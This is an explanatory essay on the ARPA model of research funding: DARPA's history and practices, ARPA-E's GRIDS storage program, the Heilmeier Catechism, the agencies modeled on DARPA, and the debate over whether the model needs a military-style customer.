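# Whether the ARPA model can be transplanted outside American defense

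## What is the ARPA model, and who has copied it?

The ARPA model is a way of funding research in which scientists and engineers join a flexible, independent agency for a few years, design research programs, choose the projects and manage them closely. It is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958. The agency became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, in 1972, and it remains the American military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA puts its budget at $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

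Historians credit DARPA with a part in the origins of the internet, the personal computer and the laser. The agency also claims a part in stealth technology and the small GPS receivers in consumer devices. Other American departments, and later other governments, wanted similar results in their own fields, so they founded agencies deliberately modeled on DARPA, or "clones", for homeland security, intelligence, energy, health, transport and general science.

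### From Sputnik to the program manager

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit. Many Americans blamed rivalry between the military services, which ran separate space programs, for their country's failure to get there first. President Eisenhower's administration set up ARPA to get around that rivalry and to prevent further technological surprises. Its first task was to oversee space activities until the civilian space agency, NASA, could begin work, and by 1960 all of ARPA's space programs had gone to NASA or the services.

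ARPA then turned to missile defense, nuclear test detection, propellants and materials. In *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, a 2009 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the engineering-policy scholar Erica Fuchs follows the historian Alex Roland in dating the agency's lasting habits to these years. ARPA took up ideas that nobody else would or could develop and carried them to proof of concept, the point at which a demonstration makes it credible that they can work. It also decided to do no research of its own and instead paid universities, companies and laboratories, known as performers, to do it.

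Program managers, temporary officials who each conceive and run a program, chose the performers. They came on loan from universities and industry for three to five years. To fund a project, a manager had to convince the director of his office and the director of ARPA. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, add that under Jack Ruina, a director in the 1960s, managers could carry unspent money into the following year and take up unsolicited proposals.

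The way DARPA works has changed over time. During the Vietnam War its research moved toward direct military applications, and Congress began to require that all military funding have a clear link to a specific military function. Some later directors chose good people and left them alone, while others set milestones and ended the projects that missed them. Scholars therefore disagree about which features belong to the model. The basic stages of a DARPA program have changed less.

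### The life of a program

A program begins when the agency hires someone to manage it. DARPA and ARPA-E, its counterpart in the US Department of Energy, can both recruit outside the normal civil-service rules, which lets them hire faster and pay more. At DARPA, current managers often approach young researchers they have met through their work. ARPA-E, which was first funded in 2009, calls its managers program directors and starts them on three-year terms. Azoulay, Fuchs and their two co-authors all took part in the National Academies' review of ARPA-E.

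The new manager looks for what people in these agencies call white space, a technical area where there is a need, little work is going on, and a targeted investment could make a large difference. The agency's leaders can steer the search by choosing whom to hire. If they want a program on geothermal energy, they can hire someone with a background in geology and leave the details to that person.

A good example is ARPA-E's 2010 storage program, Grid-Scale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage (GRIDS), directed by Mark Johnson. GRIDS addressed a gap created by wind and solar power, whose output can change sharply within minutes or hours. Johnson (2010), in *Gridscale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage (GRIDS) Program*, described a solar plant in Arizona whose output changed by 80% in five minutes, and wind power in Oregon that changed by a gigawatt in an hour. Grid operators commonly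 covered such swings with fossil-fuel plants running on standby.

Storage could do the same job without the emissions, but existing storage was in the wrong places. According to ARPA-E's *GRIDS Program Overview*, its call for applications, more than 99% of the world's grid-scale electricity storage was pumped hydropower, in which operators pump water uphill and release it through turbines when they need power. Pumped hydropower needs a suitable site, and compressed air in underground caverns, the next largest source, needs the right geology. Batteries can be installed almost anywhere, but they cost too much for wide use.

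Managers consult at length before proposing a program. ARPA-E's directors refine an idea in meetings with researchers and companies. DARPA's managers talk to military officers about what the services need, and sometimes fly in a group of scientists to think the problem through. A DARPA manager then defends the idea to the two levels of management described above. An ARPA-E director pitches it to the agency's leadership, which either accepts the program or sends the director back to explore further.

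Azoulay and colleagues report that designing a program at ARPA-E can take up to 18 months of a director's 36-month contract, so a director typically creates one program. Projects usually last about three years, so a director who spends half the term on design will leave before the projects finish unless the contract is extended.

#### The target

The design phase often produces a numerical target. For GRIDS, an installed system had to cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. ARPA-E took the number from pumped hydropower, which already cost less than that where the terrain allowed it. The goal of the program was to achieve similar costs with a device that could be installed anywhere on the grid.

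A capital cost does not by itself tell a utility what stored electricity will cost, because the same equipment is used again and again. ARPA-E made the conversion by spreading the capital cost over every cycle of charge and discharge:

cost per kWh per cycle = capital cost per kWh ÷ (number of cycles × round-trip efficiency)

With 5,000 cycles and a round-trip efficiency of 80% (the share of the electricity put in that comes back out), storage adds $100 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8), or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, to the price of the electricity. ARPA-E judged that utilities would adopt storage at about that premium. The calculation leaves out operation and maintenance, so it understates the cost of technologies that need a lot of upkeep.

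Besides meeting the cost requirement, a system had to reach full power within ten minutes and hold it for an hour, and the larger prototypes had to deliver at least 20 kilowatts. ARPA-E made these four requirements conditions of entry. It was more flexible about a second list, including the 5,000 cycles and the 80% efficiency, because it thought any really new approach would probably fall short somewhere.

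#### Choosing the teams

Applicants first sent a concept paper of at most five pages, and ARPA-E told them how interested it was before they prepared a full application. The agency was open to any type of device, naming flywheels, flow batteries, superconducting magnets and underwater compressed air as possibilities, but it ruled out incremental improvements to existing products. ARPA-E's *GRIDS Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012) lists 12 projects with a total investment of $27.7 million, an average of about $2.3 million each. One of the projects was Fluidic's, which ARPA-E (2016) describes as a metal-air storage system.

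Most public funders of research use peer review instead. A panel of outside experts scores each proposal, and the funder may then rank the proposals by average score and fund those at the top. This method draws on people who know the field and avoids relying on one official's taste, but averaging favors proposals that nobody strongly objects to. Azoulay and colleagues cite research finding that reviewers are biased against novelty, which matters a good deal to an agency meant to fund what others will not. In the ARPA model, the manager decides. DARPA's managers can do so without any external review, while ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores and comments but lets its directors depart from them.

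#### Reviewing, expanding and ending projects

An ARPA agency keeps managing a project after awarding the money, a practice called active project management. Performers report every quarter, and the manager can change the milestones, budget or length of the work, or stop it. In GRIDS, ARPA-E undertook to set intermediate "go-no go" tests for every project and to have independent partners check the devices' performance. A conventional funder largely leaves researchers alone after the award. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, goes furthest, funding scientists rather than particular projects and letting them change course as they like.

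Managers expand projects more often than they end them, though outsiders tend to notice the endings. At ARPA-E, budgets and project lengths were more likely to grow than to shrink. Azoulay and colleagues report that well-rated projects tended to get more money and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Managers can start doubtful projects partly because they can stop funding them.

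#### Handing the technology on

DARPA and ARPA-E do not manufacture anything, so a successful technology must pass to an organization that will develop, buy or use it. This step is called transition. A customer is an organization that will use or buy what a program produces, such as a military service. Johnson outlined possible handoffs for storage technology to other offices of the Department of Energy, to its loan guarantee program and to private firms and utilities, but no utility was obliged to buy.

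Azoulay and colleagues write that the $100 threshold has since become the de facto benchmark for the storage industry. Their footnote cites one example, a 2017 news item about a company that claimed to have beaten it. This is some evidence that GRIDS influenced the industry's target, but it doesn't show whether the 12 projects brought costs down.

### The Heilmeier Catechism

The questions that a manager has to answer when defending a program have a standard form. George Heilmeier, an engineer whose early work helped to make liquid crystal displays possible, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977 and left behind a list of eight, which the agency still uses. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* states that every program begins with them. In the version in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the manager must explain, in substance:

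1. what the program is trying to do, without jargon;
2. how people do it today, and where current practice runs out;
3. what is new in the approach, and why it should succeed;
4. who cares, and what difference success would make;
5. what the risks are;
6. what it will cost;
7. how long it will take;
8. which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked.

Most of these questions are easy to answer from the GRIDS documents. Current practice was pumped hydropower, which was limited by geography, and the final exam was a prototype with a credible path to $100 per kilowatt-hour. The fourth question is harder because, although wind farm operators, utilities and anyone worried about carbon emissions had reason to care about cheap storage, none of them had asked ARPA-E for it the way an air force can ask for a stealth aircraft. Agencies modeled on ARPA have also adapted the list to their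 own fields. The version used by ARPA-H (2024), the American health agency, includes a question about cost, accessibility and user experience.

### The clones

The table below lists the main clones in order of founding. Most dates come from a guide by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, says IARPA began operating in 2007, a year after the founding date others give. The budget figures come from ARPA-E's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

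| Agency | Founded | Sponsor | Latest budget found | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA (homeland security) | 2002 | US Department of Homeland Security | None found | Customs and Border Protection, Secret Service, Coast Guard |
| IARPA (intelligence) | 2006 | US Office of the Director of National Intelligence | None found | US intelligence agencies |
| ARPA-E (energy) | 2007, first funded 2009 | US Department of Energy | $350 million for 2026; $200.3 million requested for 2027 | Utilities, energy companies and manufacturers |
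| SPRIND (general) | 2019 | German government | None found | No single user; varies by project |
| ARPA-H (health) | 2022 | US Department of Health and Human Services | $945 million requested for 2027 | Patients and those who treat them |
| ARPA-I (infrastructure) | 2023 | US Department of Transportation | None found | Operators and users of transport |
| ARIA (general) | 2023 | UK government | None found | No single user; varies by program |

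An ARPA can be founded or authorized and still lack substantial funding. IFP's list of American ARPAs with substantive funding in fiscal year 2023 included DARPA, ARPA-H, ARPA-E and IARPA, but not HSARPA or ARPA-I. Congress authorized another for agriculture in 2018, but it still did not exist by January 2024 for lack of funding. ARPA-E is better established, yet its 2026 budget is about a twelfth of DARPA's, and the 2027 request would cut it by 43% while raising DARPA's by about 17%.

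Analysts disagree about whether the model can be copied. Bonvillian, a longtime specialist in American science policy, concluded in 2018 that ARPA-E and IARPA had proven the model and that other fields should consider it. Fuchs, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2009, thought the model could work elsewhere but doubted that the "DARPA wannabes" had copied much more than the initials. Others doubt that it can work elsewhere at all, because DARPA had a military that knew what it needed and could pay for it. The last column of the table gives this view some support, since only HSARPA and IARPA have users inside the government as clearly defined as DARPA's. But besides a customer, DARPA's managers had unusual discretion, political cover when projects failed, a supply of able people willing to come for a few years, and a rich national research system around them. Anyone who wants to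 build another ARPA needs to know which of these conditions DARPA's success depended on and which are missing elsewhere.

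## Which features of the model are essential?

People who have studied DARPA, or worked there, give different accounts of why it succeeds. Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E share. Three are the program manager's powers to design programs, select projects and actively manage them. The fourth is organizational flexibility, in which they include independence from the parent department, few layers of management, unusual contracts, special hiring rules and fixed terms.

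DARPA's (2016) account of its own culture also names four factors, but they are limited tenure, a sense of mission, trust and autonomy, and tolerance of failure. Managers' badges show the date they must leave, and one office director estimated that a quarter of the staff turn over each year. Staff say that people with little time left start work sooner. Newcomers also don't know which ideas have failed before, so they try them again, sometimes after better tools have made them feasible. As for failure, the agency named Chris Schulz its program manager of the year for 2011 even though both test flights of his hypersonic glider had ended after about nine minutes. Nearly all of this comes from DARPA's own people, so it is better evidence of what they value about the agency than of what produces its results.

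*Lessons from DARPA's Experience* (Van Atta, Windham and Bonvillian, 2019) gives a third list, with nine features. Two of them concern DARPA's surroundings: a well-funded customer that understands the technology, and enough political support to keep budgets stable. In the table below, "core" means a feature is on the main list, and "secondary" means it comes up elsewhere or as part of something else.

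| Feature | Azoulay and colleagues | DARPA | Van Atta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of program managers | Core | Core | Core |
| Fixed terms | Secondary | Core | Secondary |
| Active project management | Core | Secondary | Core |
| Tolerance of failure | Secondary | Core | Secondary |
| Building research communities | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Expert, well-funded customer | Not essential | Secondary | Core |

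Everyone agrees that the manager's authority is essential, but they agree on little else. Nobody treats building research communities as a core feature, which Erica Fuchs thinks is a mistake. Her paper *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* draws on about 50 interviews with managers, academics and people in industry to study one DARPA office, the Microsystems Technology Office, between 1992 and 2008. She concluded that earlier writers had paid too much attention to structure and culture and overlooked what managers do day to day. Managers look for promising directions, fund scattered researchers working on a common theme, and make those researchers present their work to one another. Their backing also persuades companies and other funders to invest, and they try to avoid supporting a technology indefinitely.

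One of Fuchs's examples concerns silicon-germanium, a semiconductor material that later went into mainstream chips. In the 1990s two researchers separately told a DARPA manager that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties in a predictable way. One of them, Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, had only two data points. The manager asked for a third, received it by fax the next day and sent Woo a small grant. He then called a senior scientist at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million. Fuchs found no joint papers or patents by the scientists, so the manager may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing.

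Richard Van Atta, a defense analyst and the first author of the nine-feature list, warned Congress in 2007 that "there is not and should not be a singular answer on 'what is DARPA.'" He has still offered lists of his own, but he and his co-authors concede that some of their nine features did not exist when the agency began, and that the emphasis has shifted since.

### DARPA under different directors

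If a feature is essential, DARPA should have had it whenever the agency was doing well. DARPA's history is long enough to check some of the candidate features this way.

In the 1960s ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Technology Office, made large block grants to universities such as MIT and Stanford, which could spend part of the money on whatever interested them. An official might telephone a researcher and ask whether he wanted to do a project. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, points out that the visions in these years often came from the office's directors, and that many program managers were carrying out somebody else's idea. The link to military needs was also loose. Larry Roberts pursued the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, on the general belief that better communication was bound to help the military somehow. The ARPANET contractor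 had equipment running on site nine months after winning the award.

Heilmeier, who took over in 1975, thought the agency had drifted too far from its mission and mocked it as "NSF West", after the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. He insisted on deliverables and milestones, and money for exploratory work became harder to get. While he was director, DARPA also developed the prototype stealth aircraft, one of its best-known military successes. Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs* traces the idea to Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official responsible for air warfare, rather than to a program manager. Myers mentioned it in 1974 to a deputy office director at DARPA, who had a manager recently arrived from the Air Force approach aircraft companies. Heilmeier then refused to go ahead with a full-scale flight demonstration unless the Air Force supported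 it, and senior Pentagon officials had to broker a deal. The prototype flew in 1977 and led to the F-117A.

Heilmeier's successor, Robert Fossum, relaxed the pressure and increased basic research in computing. In the 1990s, managers in the Microsystems Technology Office issued broad calls for proposals with few checks on whether projects met their targets. Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, tightened control again. He tied funding to go/no-go reviews, and many of his calls required universities and start-ups to join teams led by established companies. He often also wanted a "budget wedge," a military service's formal promise to keep paying for a technology if the research met its benchmarks.

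Fuchs reports that the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half under Tether, while the total stayed constant. The figure comes from two articles published in 2005, during a dispute over computing research, and may cover only computer science, not the whole agency. Many computer scientists felt the change, and some critics said DARPA was dead.

Fuchs thinks they were wrong. When she compared the two periods, she found managers working in much the same way, but with different people. One program under Tether aimed to use light to send data within computer chips. Its teams, mostly led by companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, had to demonstrate working devices within nine months to continue. The managers still collected ideas from researchers, backed rival approaches and made competitors present their results to one another. But they now connected large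 companies with start-ups and universities, whereas before 2001 they had mainly connected star scientists. Ambitious work also remained possible, at least for some. Gilliam cites Geoff Ling, whose program under Tether made major advances in artificial arms controlled by the user's nervous system.

This history suggests that several of the features people have called essential may not be. DARPA has succeeded with strict milestones and with loose ones. Its ideas have come from managers, from their bosses and from elsewhere in the Pentagon. The feature best supported by this history is an identifiable official who works closely with researchers and has money to spend and some freedom in how to spend it. Gilliam reaches a similar conclusion, though he allows that the official may be an office director and adds a clear relationship with a customer.

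Still, a practice can last for decades without contributing to an agency's success. DARPA's offices have always been near Washington, for example, but nobody thinks their location explains the internet. Cases where a feature was missing would help show whether it is necessary, but the literature has few of them. Cheney and Van Atta chose nine programs on which information was easy to get, and relied on a single interview for most of them. Several interviewees said their own program was atypical, and one of the study's findings is that "Atypical programs are common." Fuchs studied a single office, and her evidence that the managers' habits lasted is stronger than her evidence that those habits caused DARPA's successes.

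Van Atta and colleagues do describe one project as an ignominious failure. Project AGILE, which DARPA started soon after its founding and ran for about a decade, provided technical support for counterinsurgency in Vietnam. It lacked nearly all the features on their list. But they also say it may have failed because DARPA was looking for technical solutions to a political problem, in which case better management might not have saved it.

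### Do the features only work together?

Looking for one essential feature could be a mistake. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the four elements are complements, meaning that adopting one raises the benefit of adopting another. The idea comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who applied it to the organization of manufacturing in 1990. Azoulay and colleagues argue that every element of an ARPA agency depends on able and independent managers, and that people who have real authority over one stage of a program are better prepared to use it at the next.

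Suppose an agency is considering two features, discretion in choosing projects and active management of them afterwards. The figures in this illustration are invented and measure the value of the resulting research.

| | Researchers run their own projects | Manager can change or end projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers' scores decide** | 10 | 9 |
| **Manager decides** | 8 | 14 |

Discretion alone lowers the value from 10 to 8, because the manager takes more risks and then has to live with all of them. Active management alone lowers it to 9. The reviewers have picked safe projects, so there is less to gain from ending any of them, and the researchers have lost some freedom. With both features the value is 14. The features are complements because discretion adds more when active management is already there:

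14 − 9 = 5, compared with 8 − 10 = −2

An agency with these numbers should copy both features or neither, but it would have trouble learning this by experiment. If it tried discretion alone for a few years, results would get worse and it would drop the feature. The same thing would happen if it then tried active management alone. Testing one feature at a time is a natural way to evaluate an agency, but here it would lead the agency to reject a combination worth 40% more than what it had.

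However, complementarity doesn't by itself make a partial copy worse than none. If the 8 were 11 and the 9 were 12, discretion would add 1 alone and 2 alongside active management. The features would still be complements, but an agency that adopted one would do better than an agency that adopted neither. Partial copying is harmful only if each feature does damage on its own. Azoulay and colleagues say that mixing and matching would be less effective than adopting the whole set, not that it would be harmful. They also say that nobody has yet explored these interactions in research programs.

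Active management may hold back some high-impact research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found in 2011 that scientists with open-ended funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published more high-impact papers than similar scientists with National Institutes of Health grants for defined aims. An agency that takes control away from researchers therefore needs to make up for that loss, and in the ARPA model the manager's own exploration is supposed to do so.

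DARPA's early computing office makes it harder to believe the stronger claim, that adopting half of the ARPA model is worse than adopting none of it. The office had a great deal of discretion and, apart from quarterly reports, rather little of the control that Heilmeier and Tether later imposed. That would put it near the 8 in the table, the worst position, yet it funded the ARPANET. Perhaps it was unusually lucky in its field and its people, but anyone who makes the stronger claim has to explain why it did so well.

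### When is a copy a cargo cult?

Critics of the clones sometimes call them cargo cults, meaning that they copy DARPA's visible forms without whatever made those forms work. To support this charge, a critic has to show that the clone lacks something DARPA had, that the missing feature contributed to DARPA's results, and that nothing in the new agency does the same job. The first is often easy to show, but critics usually lack evidence for the other two.

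In 2009, Fuchs wrote that it was unclear what the clones had copied besides the initials. Her doubt was fair at the time, because ARPA-E had one program manager and no director, and she saw no sign that it would adopt DARPA's way of building communities. Nine years later, she and other researchers used both ARPA-E and DARPA to define the model. By then, ARPA-E's program directors were introducing academics to possible commercial partners and its performers were meeting every year, though DARPA's managers seem to do more to assemble teams. Her original doubt about ARPA-E has therefore largely gone, though this doesn't mean that the agency will match DARPA's results.

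Adam Russell had the same worry about ARPA-H, which the US health secretary chose him in 2022 to lead until it had a permanent director. Russell, an anthropologist, had spent 11 years at IARPA and DARPA. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, a 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls his fear that ARPA-H would end up with "all the ARPA window dressing and none of the substance." His budget was uncertain, his small staff had little ARPA experience, and members of Congress disagreed about what the agency was for. At first he didn't have the authority to hire program managers.

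An agency can sensibly adapt a DARPA practice by changing its form while keeping its function. ARPA-E, for example, adopted advisory reviews because clean energy is more exposed politically than defense, but the program director still makes the decision. Imitation is empty when a practice continues without serving its purpose. The Heilmeier questions are supposed to expose a weak program before the agency pays for it, but Russell has seen people use them to justify decisions they had already made by instinct. An outsider who saw only the paperwork could easily mistake this for proper use of the questions.

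DARPA has also had to adapt its own practices. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 limited contact between officials and potential contractors, which program managers had relied on to work out what was feasible and who could do it. One of them, Paul Losleben, said he was accomplishing less with twice the money because he had lost the freedom to interact with researchers and shape the program. Another, Ronald Ohlander, minded less, since his budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million. Their colleague Stephen Squires devised a looser way of soliciting proposals. It developed into the Broad Agency Announcement, in which DARPA describes the problems it wants to solve and invites ideas. Gilliam calls it a wonderful innovation that was only necessary because of the new rules. The announcements were a way around the limits on talking to researchers, so a clone that used them without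 those conversations would miss their purpose.

### Untested predictions

Calling an agency a cargo cult implies knowing which features of the model are essential, and Russell doubts that anybody knows this. He argues that there have been too few ARPAs to establish what matters, and the small sample affects any evaluation of them. He therefore treats all advice about the model, including his own, as a prediction of what an agency will get if it follows the advice. Some of the advice is hard to follow together. For example, an ARPA should end many ideas early but avoid ending the ones that would have worked.

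Russell adds six predictions and expects at least a few to be wrong. He predicts that an ARPA will do better if it has an origin story that keeps its staff feeling the urgency of the mission, as Sputnik does for DARPA. He also expects it to do better if it applies a clear framework to its decisions, takes the human side of management seriously, and recruits people who move between fields, because they may be better than established experts at learning from failure. He expects it to do worse if it protects its reputation by choosing problems with ready solutions, or if powerful supporters interfere with what it funds.

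Russell suggests a way to prove each prediction wrong. To test the one about origin stories, an agency could ask its staff what they think their "Sputnik moment" was and why their agency is needed to prevent another. If people at the more successful agencies are no more likely to share an answer than people elsewhere, the prediction looks wrong. But this test requires deciding which agencies are more successful, and he admits that nobody is sure how to measure an ARPA's impact.

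His test for overly safe choices is more practical. He wants agencies to routinely estimate the risk of every project and then track how many fail. He says the unofficial view in the field is that between 5% and 30% of programs should succeed. If managers gave each of 50 projects a 20% chance of success, about ten should succeed. If 40 do, the managers were taking much smaller risks than they said, and the agency can learn this without waiting decades to see which technologies changed the world. The test does depend on an honest definition of success, since a manager who sets easy milestones can make a safe project look like a risky one that succeeded. Agencies may also not want to collect these numbers. As Russell observes, publishing them invites criticism, and an ARPA has few career officials to defend it.

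### Which fields suit the model?

Even a faithful copy could fail if it works on the wrong kind of problem. Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for a field in which an ARPA makes sense.

The field needs a mission with measurable goals, because a manager who can't track progress can't set useful milestones or decide that a project has missed one. ARPA-E's cost target for grid storage easily meets this requirement. The authors doubt that the BRAIN Initiative of the National Institutes of Health does, because it aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain and nobody has a practical way to measure progress toward that. They also exclude research with no practical goal, such as high-energy physics.

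This condition fits ARPA-E better than it fits the DARPA of the 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's computing office, promoted what he called an "intergalactic computer network", and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured progress toward that each quarter. Either the condition is too strict, or the early office used a different model and its successes are weaker evidence about modern ARPAs than the founders of modern ARPAs tend to assume.

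The technology should also be young, with a lot of room to improve. The paper uses the S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. Progress is slow at first, then speeds up, and slows again as the technology matures. An ARPA belongs near the beginning, where the technology exists but few people have explored it. Other funders find this stage awkward because a dollar buys less visible progress there than on the steep part of the curve. An ARPA bets that a concentrated push will get the technology to the steep part. Extending mature technologies and doing pure science are jobs for other organizations, though an ARPA program may have to do some science along the way.

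Finally, there should be obstacles between research and use, because a government agency has less to add where companies already take good ideas to market. In energy, new technologies often need a lot of capital to demonstrate and have to compete with established suppliers from the day they go on sale. In defense, secrecy can prevent a company from selling an invention to anyone but the military. The authors contrast both with pharmaceuticals, where start-ups take drugs through early trials and larger companies then buy them. They wrote four years before ARPA-H existed, but their reasoning suggests that it should fund parts of medicine where no such route exists, rather than conventional drug development.

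The obstacles a program looks for remain when it ends. A battery company with a successful prototype still has to find scarce capital and compete with established firms. ARPA-E has a team to help those it funds with this, but in 2017 a National Academies committee said that the effort needed rethinking. DARPA has often been able to turn to the armed services as a customer, and the economist David Mowery considers this single customer essential to its success. Azoulay and colleagues disagree. They note that the military now accounts for only a very small part of the demand for some technologies it depends on, such as microprocessors, and conclude that the military's clear mission has mattered more to DARPA than its purchases.

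## Does the model need a customer like the military?

Mowery made his argument in March 2006, when Congress was considering whether to create ARPA-E. The record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science's *Should Congress Establish "ARPA-E," the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy?* (2006), shows that he wanted the government to spend more on energy research and thought its past spending had been worthwhile on the whole. But he doubted that DARPA was the right model. DARPA had a clear mission and a single customer, while an energy agency would have many groups of users with conflicting needs, in a field where politicians kept changing their goals.

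He worried most about what happens after the research. A new energy technology does no good until people use it widely, and the first version is often expensive, unreliable and awkward. It improves as users learn to run it and manufacturers hear about the problems. The Defense Department can start this process by buying the technology, but ARPA-E would have no comparable purchasing power behind it.

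Other critics, whose objections the committee's staff summarized, added that DARPA's managers can choose targets more easily because the government will be the main or only buyer. Companies can also expect to be paid if they succeed, and a military buyer usually cares less about price than a household or a utility does.

### What a customer provides

These arguments combine three things a customer can do for an agency: tell it what the customer needs, buy the first products, and pay to turn prototypes into products. An agency could get these kinds of help from different places.

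In *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), a former Director of Defense Research and Engineering described several ways the Pentagon tells DARPA what it needs. Officers who understand technology work at DARPA for a while and then return to their services. The services also help fund some projects and often test the prototypes. This contact matters because a new device has to fit the customer's equipment, procedures and habits, which an outside technical expert may not know.

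The first purchases help in other ways. Mowery said the military generally paid high prices for early semiconductors and computers, so new suppliers soon became profitable. It also bought enough for them to learn to manufacture more cheaply, which eventually made their products competitive in civilian markets. Meanwhile, the suppliers improved the design and made the products easier to use.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the value of early orders. Suppose a company's first grid batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity to make, utilities will pay only $100, and the cost falls by 20% each time the company's total output doubles.

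| Order | Size | Cost per kWh | Extra cost above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 kWh | $200 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 kWh | $160 | $600,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 kWh | $128 | $560,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 kWh | $102.40 | $96,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 kWh | $81.92 | None |

A customer that takes the first four orders at cost pays about $2.3 million more than a utility would have paid. After that, the company can sell to utilities without help. If nobody takes those orders, the company never gets the production experience it needs to make its batteries cheaper, however good the research was. But the early customer risks paying much more. If the cost falls by only 10% with each doubling of cumulative production, the customer has to take seven orders and pay about $12.3 million extra before the batteries are cheap enough for utilities.

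#### The extended pipeline

The third kind of help, money for later development, is central to what Bonvillian, in *IARPA*, calls the "extended pipeline". Most American research agencies pay for research and leave industry to develop the results. Many technologies get stuck in between, in the "valley of death", because the research grant has ended and investors still think the product is too risky. In the extended pipeline, the Defense Department pays for the research, the advanced prototype, the demonstration and the testing, and often buys the first products. Bonvillian traces the arrangement to the Cold War, when the department couldn't wait for industry to develop new technology. He credits it with most of the major waves of innovation since then, including electronics, space technology and computing.

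DARPA pays for only part of this pipeline, so some of the credit people give its managers belongs to larger budgets elsewhere in the Pentagon. A government that copies DARPA doesn't get those budgets.

The physicist Steven Chu, who had served on the National Academies panel that proposed ARPA-E, answered this at the 2006 hearing. He said the Defense Department rarely builds anything itself, so DARPA's real customer is the defense industry, and energy companies could be ARPA-E's customers in the same way. He is right that industry builds the products, but a defense contractor develops DARPA's ideas because it expects the Pentagon to buy the result, while an energy company has to find its own buyers.

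### Does the mission matter more than the purchase?

Fuchs and the other researchers who reject Mowery's view rely mainly on the history of computing. In her 2009 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Fuchs points out that the government owned most of the country's computers in 1960, the year she gives for ARPA's first funding of the field. By the 1990s commercial technology was ahead of military technology, and Defense Secretary William Perry was encouraging the services to adapt commercial products. DARPA still seeded new technologies, and its work on processors contributed to the microprocessors in personal computers. Because of the same shift in demand, Azoulay and colleagues consider the mission more important than military purchases.

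The history of computing supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that DARPA can influence an industry in which the military has become a minor customer. But the government was the main customer while the industry was young, which is when Mowery thinks a customer matters most. By the time the military's share had shrunk, companies and households were buying computers in large numbers, so neither period shows what happens to a new technology that nobody is ready to buy.

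Fuchs thinks a technology needs some market, but that the military doesn't have to be an early customer. For clean energy, she suggests creating a market through carbon prices or standards. Mowery recommended much the same. They disagree about whether an ARPA is worth creating in a field where the government still has to create the market, and Fuchs is more hopeful.

The answer depends partly on what the technology offers its users. Early computers did things no other machine could, so some buyers accepted a high price. A new power plant or battery usually supplies the same electricity as an old one. Melanie Kenderdine, a former Department of Energy official, told the 2006 hearing that energy companies judge research by its effect on the price of a commodity. She added that a successful invention could make their existing plants worthless. ARPA-E's potential customers therefore have less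 reason to buy early, and some would lose money if its programs succeeded.

In 2006, the House passed a bill to ask the National Academies whether DARPA was a suitable model for energy, where the government would not be the main customer and cost would be important. The bill died in the Senate, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007.

### DARPA's own record

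If a military customer were enough to bring technology into use, DARPA should have a good record of transition, but nobody can say exactly how good its record is. According to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, DARPA successfully completed 150 programs between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 but defined and assessed transition too inconsistently for the auditors to report a reliable rate. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) mentions one outcome that appeared as "follow-on development", which the auditors classed as a non-transition because the program had lost its funding.

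The auditors examined a random sample of ten programs and found that the factors that contributed most to transition were military or commercial demand and a link to an area where DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally present from the start. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) lists the other two factors as cooperation between researchers and the intended users, and success in meeting clear technical goals. Ten programs are too few to rank these factors with much confidence, but the result gives Mowery some support. It also supports Fuchs, since commercial demand counted as well as military demand.

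DARPA treated transition as a much lower priority than creating radically new technology. It left the job largely to its program managers, gave them little training for it, and did not regularly assess their transition plans when it reviewed their programs. GAO recommended more training, regular assessments and wider sharing of technical data. The Defense Department replied that its existing training and reviews were adequate, and it refused to require more data sharing. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

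The department had some reason to resist. A manager who needs a committed buyer at the outset will tend to choose projects that the services already want. The Air Force supported a full-scale demonstration of stealth only after senior officials had brokered a deal, and DARPA might never have explored the idea if it had needed that support from the start. But an agency that waits until the end to look for a buyer may finish a good prototype that no service has money to develop.

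DARPA can also miss something its customer wants. Representative Judy Biggert told the House Committee on Science about scientists in her district who had found a way to make cheap titanium powder. By her account, the Army quickly saw the potential but DARPA turned the scientists down, and offered a small sum only after they had raised private money and built a pilot plant. This is one side of the story, from a politician defending her constituents, but it suggests that DARPA can be out of touch with the services even though they share a department.

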